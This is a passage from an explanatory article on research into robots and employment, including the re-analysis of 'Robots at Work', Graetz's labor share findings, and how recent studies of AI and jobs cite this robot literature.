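Bekhtiar and colleagues softened their verdict on "Robots at Work" during 2021. In February, they wrote that the original effects "collapse" and could not be replicated in an analysis of only highly robotizing sectors, though their abstract added that age controls restored the productivity effect. By December, they emphasized how heavily the results depend on the choice of industries and reported a halved but positive effect on productivity.

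They also withdrew a stronger claim about later years. In the February version they found no effects between 2008 and 2015 and inferred that robots had become less relevant at the industry level. The December version starts in 2010, which leaves out the financial crisis. Its productivity estimate for robotizing industries is 0.749, slightly above the estimate for the earlier period, but the standard error is 0.562, and they call the results inconclusive.

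Bekhtiar and colleagues published the final article in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2024. Its replication package contains separate rankings for manufacturing and for other industries, as well as the original ranking of all industries. Estimates based on the separate rankings would not be directly comparable with those in the working papers, because a move from the bottom to the top of a separate ranking covers a different range of robot use.

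### Firms that grow and rivals that shrink

Industry averages also don't show how few plants use robots. Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier (2020), in *Robot Adoption at German Plants*, found robots in 1.55 percent of German plants and 8.22 percent of manufacturing plants. Even in car making and plastics, the industries that use them most, three quarters of plants had none.

*Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups*, which reviews research on firms, industries and regions, describes mixed results for industries and regions but growing employment inside the firms that automate. Part of this difference may be due to selection, because the firms that adopt robots might have grown faster anyway. Deng and colleagues found that larger plants and exporters were more likely to adopt robots, as did Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka in a study of Spanish manufacturers.

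Even if robots do cause a firm to grow, it may grow by taking sales from competitors. Suppose an industry has ten firms with 100 workers each, and every worker makes one car seat a day. One firm buys robots and needs only 80 workers to make 100 seats. It cuts its price and sells 150, for which it needs 120 workers. If 40 of the 50 extra sales come from the other nine firms, those firms lose 40 jobs. The firm with robots has grown by 20 percent and its rivals have shrunk by about 4 percent, but the industry has gone from 1,000 jobs to 980. If all 50 extra seats had gone to new customers, the industry would have 1,020 jobs.

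Acemoglu and Restrepo found this pattern in France, in a study with Claire Lelarge. Manufacturers that adopted robots increased employment, their competitors reduced it, and the net effect on industry employment was negative. Bekhtiar and colleagues warn that their positive estimate for hours could likewise reflect jobs lost in the same industry in other countries, and that no conclusion about employment in the whole economy can be drawn from it.

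*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) uses a different source of variation, changes in robot prices in Japan. Its data include the unit price of robots by the task they perform, which the IFR data lack for most countries. If welding robots become cheaper while assembly robots do not, the cost of automating falls more in car making, which needs a lot of welding, than in electronics. Adachi and colleagues compared industries, and then local areas, by how far the prices of the robots they use had fallen. They found that lower prices increased both the number of robots and employment.

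An advantage of this design is that it uses the prices firms pay for robots instead of guessing from job titles which industries will find them useful. It still assumes that prices fell for reasons unrelated to how well the industries buying the robots were doing, which is harder to be sure of in a country that makes so many of them. Japan, like Germany, also exports a large share of its cars, so some of the additional jobs may have moved there from foreign competitors.

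## How the paper is used in arguments about AI and jobs (2020 to 2026)

Comparisons between industries, towns or firms, even flawless ones, cannot settle whether automation has reduced the demand for labor in the economy as a whole. Graetz (2020) addressed this question in *Labor Demand in the Past, Present, and Future*, using a method that Acemoglu and Restrepo had developed. He found that automation outpaced the creation of new tasks between 1987 and 2007 in the United States and in five European economies (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom).

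### Graetz's later views

His evidence is the labor share, the part of GDP that workers receive as pay. By definition, wages grow at the rate of productivity growth plus the rate at which the labor share changes:

$\Delta \log w = \Delta \log (Y/N) + \Delta \log s_N$

Here *w* is the average wage, *Y/N* is output per person and $s_N$ is the labor share. If the share falls from 60 to 57 percent, wages end up about 5 percent behind productivity. Between 1987 and 2007, employees' share fell by 2 to 3 percentage points in five of the six countries and by about 8 in Germany.

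Graetz split the change in labor's share into three parts. Labor's share can fall because industries that spend little on labor grow faster than others (the composition effect). It can also change because machines get cheaper relative to workers (the substitution effect). He assumed that firms buy only somewhat more machines in response, so they spend less on them and labor's share rises slightly. The rest is the change in task content, which is negative if machines take over existing tasks faster than new tasks appear for people. The change in task content was about −10 percent everywhere except France, where the decline was less than 5 percent. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, the loss of existing tasks and the creation of new ones had cancelled out in the United States between 1948 and 1987.

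Task content is whatever the other two parts leave unexplained, so changes in it could also reflect rising profits or work moving abroad. Graetz's main new evidence for a technological cause is that task content changed in similar ways across countries. A 1 percent decline in task content in an American industry was associated with a decline of 0.2 to 0.5 percent in the same industry in Europe, while the raw labor shares showed no such pattern. Offshoring could produce the same pattern if it affected the same industries everywhere, though Acemoglu and Restrepo had found that controlling for it barely weakened the link between task content and automation in the United States.

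This result is gloomier than the one most people remember from "Robots at Work", but the two are compatible. Hours can hold steady while labor's share of income falls, as long as output grows faster than pay. The labor share estimates in "Robots at Work" were also negative, but very imprecise.

Graetz, Michaels and three others also followed Swedish workers who in 1985 held jobs in occupations that later declined. Over the next 28 years, these workers earned 2 to 5 percent less than comparable workers, and the lowest earners in those occupations lost 8 to 11 percent. Such losses are much larger in a weak economy. American men who are laid off in a mass layoff lose about 1.5 years' worth of earnings when unemployment is below 6 percent, and almost 3 years' worth when it is above 8 percent.

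Governments forecast demand for individual occupations fairly well, but Graetz saw no comparable effort for labor as a whole. In a 2017 panel of economists, 38 percent agreed that robots and AI would substantially increase long-term unemployment, 33 percent disagreed and 29 percent were uncertain. Graetz proposed prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. One contract would have paid €1 if real wages in the European Union grew more slowly than productivity from 2020 to 2025. A price of 70 cents would mean that traders put the probability at roughly 70 percent. People with private knowledge of a coming technology would have an incentive to trade on it, which surveys don't offer. Gambling laws could be an obstacle, and it may be hard to keep people trading a contract that takes years to pay out. A payout also wouldn't show why wages had lagged, since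 a burst of inflation could trigger it just as automation could.

Graetz sounded more optimistic in *The technology shift*, a 2022 Uppsala University interview. He said it was a mistake to believe that the number of jobs is fixed, because people who earn money also spend it, which creates work for others. He also said that adapting to new technology had never been a problem in the long term, and that his big concern was that technology might change too quickly for people to keep up. That fits the 2020 paper reasonably well. The number of jobs can grow while labor's share shrinks, and if automation advances much faster than new tasks appear within a few years, many people will need new work just when demand for labor is weak. But "the long term" leaves out losses like those in the Swedish research, where the 28 years of lower earnings are most of a working life.

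Since then, Graetz has kept working on technology and jobs, but apparently not on AI in particular. His August 2025 CV lists a 2023 report on structural change in the Swedish labor market and a new working paper on how firms adopt technology in a crisis (Graetz, 2025). AI does not appear in any of the titles.

### What writers on AI take from the robot studies

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) cite "Robots at Work" and "Robots and Jobs" as evidence that studies of robots and employment "reach opposing conclusions". They give this as a reason for humility about predicting the effects of AI. Their claim overstates the conflict between these two papers. "Robots at Work" found no significant effect on hours, but its confidence interval includes large losses, and it compares industries instead of towns. The claim fits the wider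 literature better, since the Japanese study found that cheaper robots increased employment.

Massenkoff and McCrory's own test has the same difficulty. They compared unemployment among the quarter of workers whose tasks people most often hand to AI with unemployment among the 30 percent whose tasks hardly appear in the usage data. They found no clear change in the gap since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and estimate that they could have detected a change of about 1 percentage point. But if unemployment rose equally in both groups, they would not attribute the rise to AI. For much the same reason, Graetz and Michaels could not detect effects that spread beyond the robot-using industries.

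Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, also cite both papers, to make the narrower and more accurate point that data on installed robots measure where robots already are, not where they could go. (Replaceable hours was meant to predict where robots would go, but it started from a list of what robots could already do.) To look further ahead, they had a language model rate how closely 16 robotic capabilities, such as grasping objects or moving over rough ground, relate to 52 human abilities, and combined the ratings into a score for each of 774 occupations.

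Pile-driver operators, sewing machine operators and truck drivers are near the top of the list, and construction and farming as a whole rank high. Both industries had almost no robots in the years that "Robots at Work" covers, so if robots spread to building sites and farms, the old estimates will be little help in predicting the effects. The new scores don't predict those effects either. Sartor and colleagues describe the scores as an upper bound because they leave out costs, regulation and what robots can do today, and the scores don't distinguish between robots that replace workers and robots that help them.

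Neither of these studies uses "Robots at Work" to forecast what AI will do to employment. Writers who draw a more pessimistic lesson can find stronger support in "Robots and Jobs". *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models the effects of AI in developing countries, cites that paper as evidence that displacement dominated where robots were common. It reports losses of 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42 percent of wages per robot per thousand workers as effects on local labor markets, but these are the national estimates, which Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated with their trade model. Their local estimates are nearly twice as large. The mistake understates the local losses, but it also makes a result that depends on many assumptions look like a direct measurement.

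Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, makes a similar mistake. He cites the 2020 article for a loss of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points in local employment, but that range comes from the national estimates in the 2017 draft. His conclusion is more careful. He compares the American losses with the German and Japanese results, and warns against applying the American numbers "mechanically" to other countries or to future humanoid robots. He does not use "Robots at Work" there, though it would have suited his argument.

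Optimists also sometimes make their case without citing "Robots at Work". The White House cited the paper's growth estimates in its 2016 report on AI, but White House economists mention neither robot study when they discuss AI and jobs in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). They argue from steam power, electricity, computers and the internet, which eventually raised employment and earnings. For AI to do the same, they write, it must make workers much more productive, the savings must lead to lower prices, and demand must then grow faster than the labor needed per unit falls.

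The estimates in "Robots at Work" support the condition about productivity and, less firmly since the re-analysis, the one about prices. The paper's estimates for hours could not settle whether demand grew enough. An optimist could therefore cite the paper for growth and cheaper goods, but would need other evidence for the claim about jobs.

### From robots to AI

Evidence about robots is relevant to AI mainly because economists expect AI to affect employment through the same channels, the displacement effect and the productivity effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *Generative AI* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England staff blog, both explain AI's effects this way. There is also good evidence that AI makes people more productive. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), puts the gains at 20 to 60 percent in controlled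 experiments and 15 to 30 percent in real workplaces.

The effect of a productivity gain on jobs also depends on demand. Marciniak describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent. The company could handle the same number of problems with 13 percent fewer agents, but it would need as many agents as before if cheaper support led it to take on 15 percent more problems. An estimate based on car factories cannot show which outcome is closer to the truth, because demand for support may respond to its cost quite differently from demand for cars.

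The size of the saving also matters. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeat Acemoglu's warning about "so-so automation", machines that are only slightly better than the workers they replace. A robot that costs nearly as much as a welder is one example, and a chatbot that costs nearly as much as a support agent could be another.

So the mechanism probably carries over to AI, but the numbers may not. The robots of 1993 to 2007 did narrow physical tasks in industries that made up a third of the economy or less. People who lost factory work, or never got it, could look for jobs elsewhere. In Germany they mostly found work in business services such as IT, and AI can do some of that work too. According to ratings that Massenkoff and McCrory use, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90 percent in office and administrative ones.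 Actual use was much lower in their data, where Anthropic's Claude covered 33 percent of computing and mathematical tasks. If AI and robots replace workers in offices and factories at the same time, fewer people will be able to move from one to the other.

AI also affects different workers than robots do. Massenkoff and McCrory found that workers in the occupations most exposed to AI earned 47 percent more than workers in occupations with no exposure, so the evidence in "Robots at Work" about low-skilled workers is a poor guide to who will lose out.

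New tasks may not help workers as much as they used to. In the model behind Graetz's decomposition, new tasks raise the demand for labor because people do them better than machines. That assumption was safe for a welding arm, which cannot program or repair itself, but is less safe for AI, which may learn a new task as soon as people do. The Council of Economic Advisers, though optimistic, similarly says that AI might break the historical pattern if it can work as independently as people do.

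Another issue is speed, which Graetz raised as a concern in 2022. Average robot density took fourteen years to grow about two and a half times. Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper (2026) report in *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* that about a third of people in the European Union used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT. But trying a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a production line. Sartor and colleagues cite a finding that AI is deeply integrated in only 11 percent of the large American companies in the S&P 500. AI may therefore reach many workplaces quickly and still take years to change how they operate.

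The distinction between AI and robots is becoming less clear. Traditional industrial robots were best at repeating the same operations in a controlled setting. With AI, robots can recognize objects, adapt their movements and learn from demonstrations, so automation can spread from welding and painting to warehouses, farms and construction, as Marciniak argues. Sartor and colleagues point out that the time and skill needed to install and program a robot are major barriers to adoption, and that AI could lower them. If it does, the slow growth of 1993 to 2007 will be a poor guide to how fast robots spread. So far, though, the evidence on adoption comes mostly from conventional robots in factories and warehouses.

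If AI reduces employment, the losses may appear first among people looking for their first job. When robots reduced employment in German manufacturing, much of the loss came from young people who never got factory jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory found a possible sign of the same effect from AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 were 14 percent less likely to start a job in an occupation exposed to AI than in 2022. But this drop is only just statistically significant, and the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to school.

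The results of other studies vary by country. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed evidence that American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of junior employees by 13 percent, while the effects in Denmark were smaller than 1 percent. Companies that adopt AI may differ from those that don't, as companies that adopted robots did. The Danish result doesn't refute the American one, just as the German result for robots didn't refute "Robots and Jobs".
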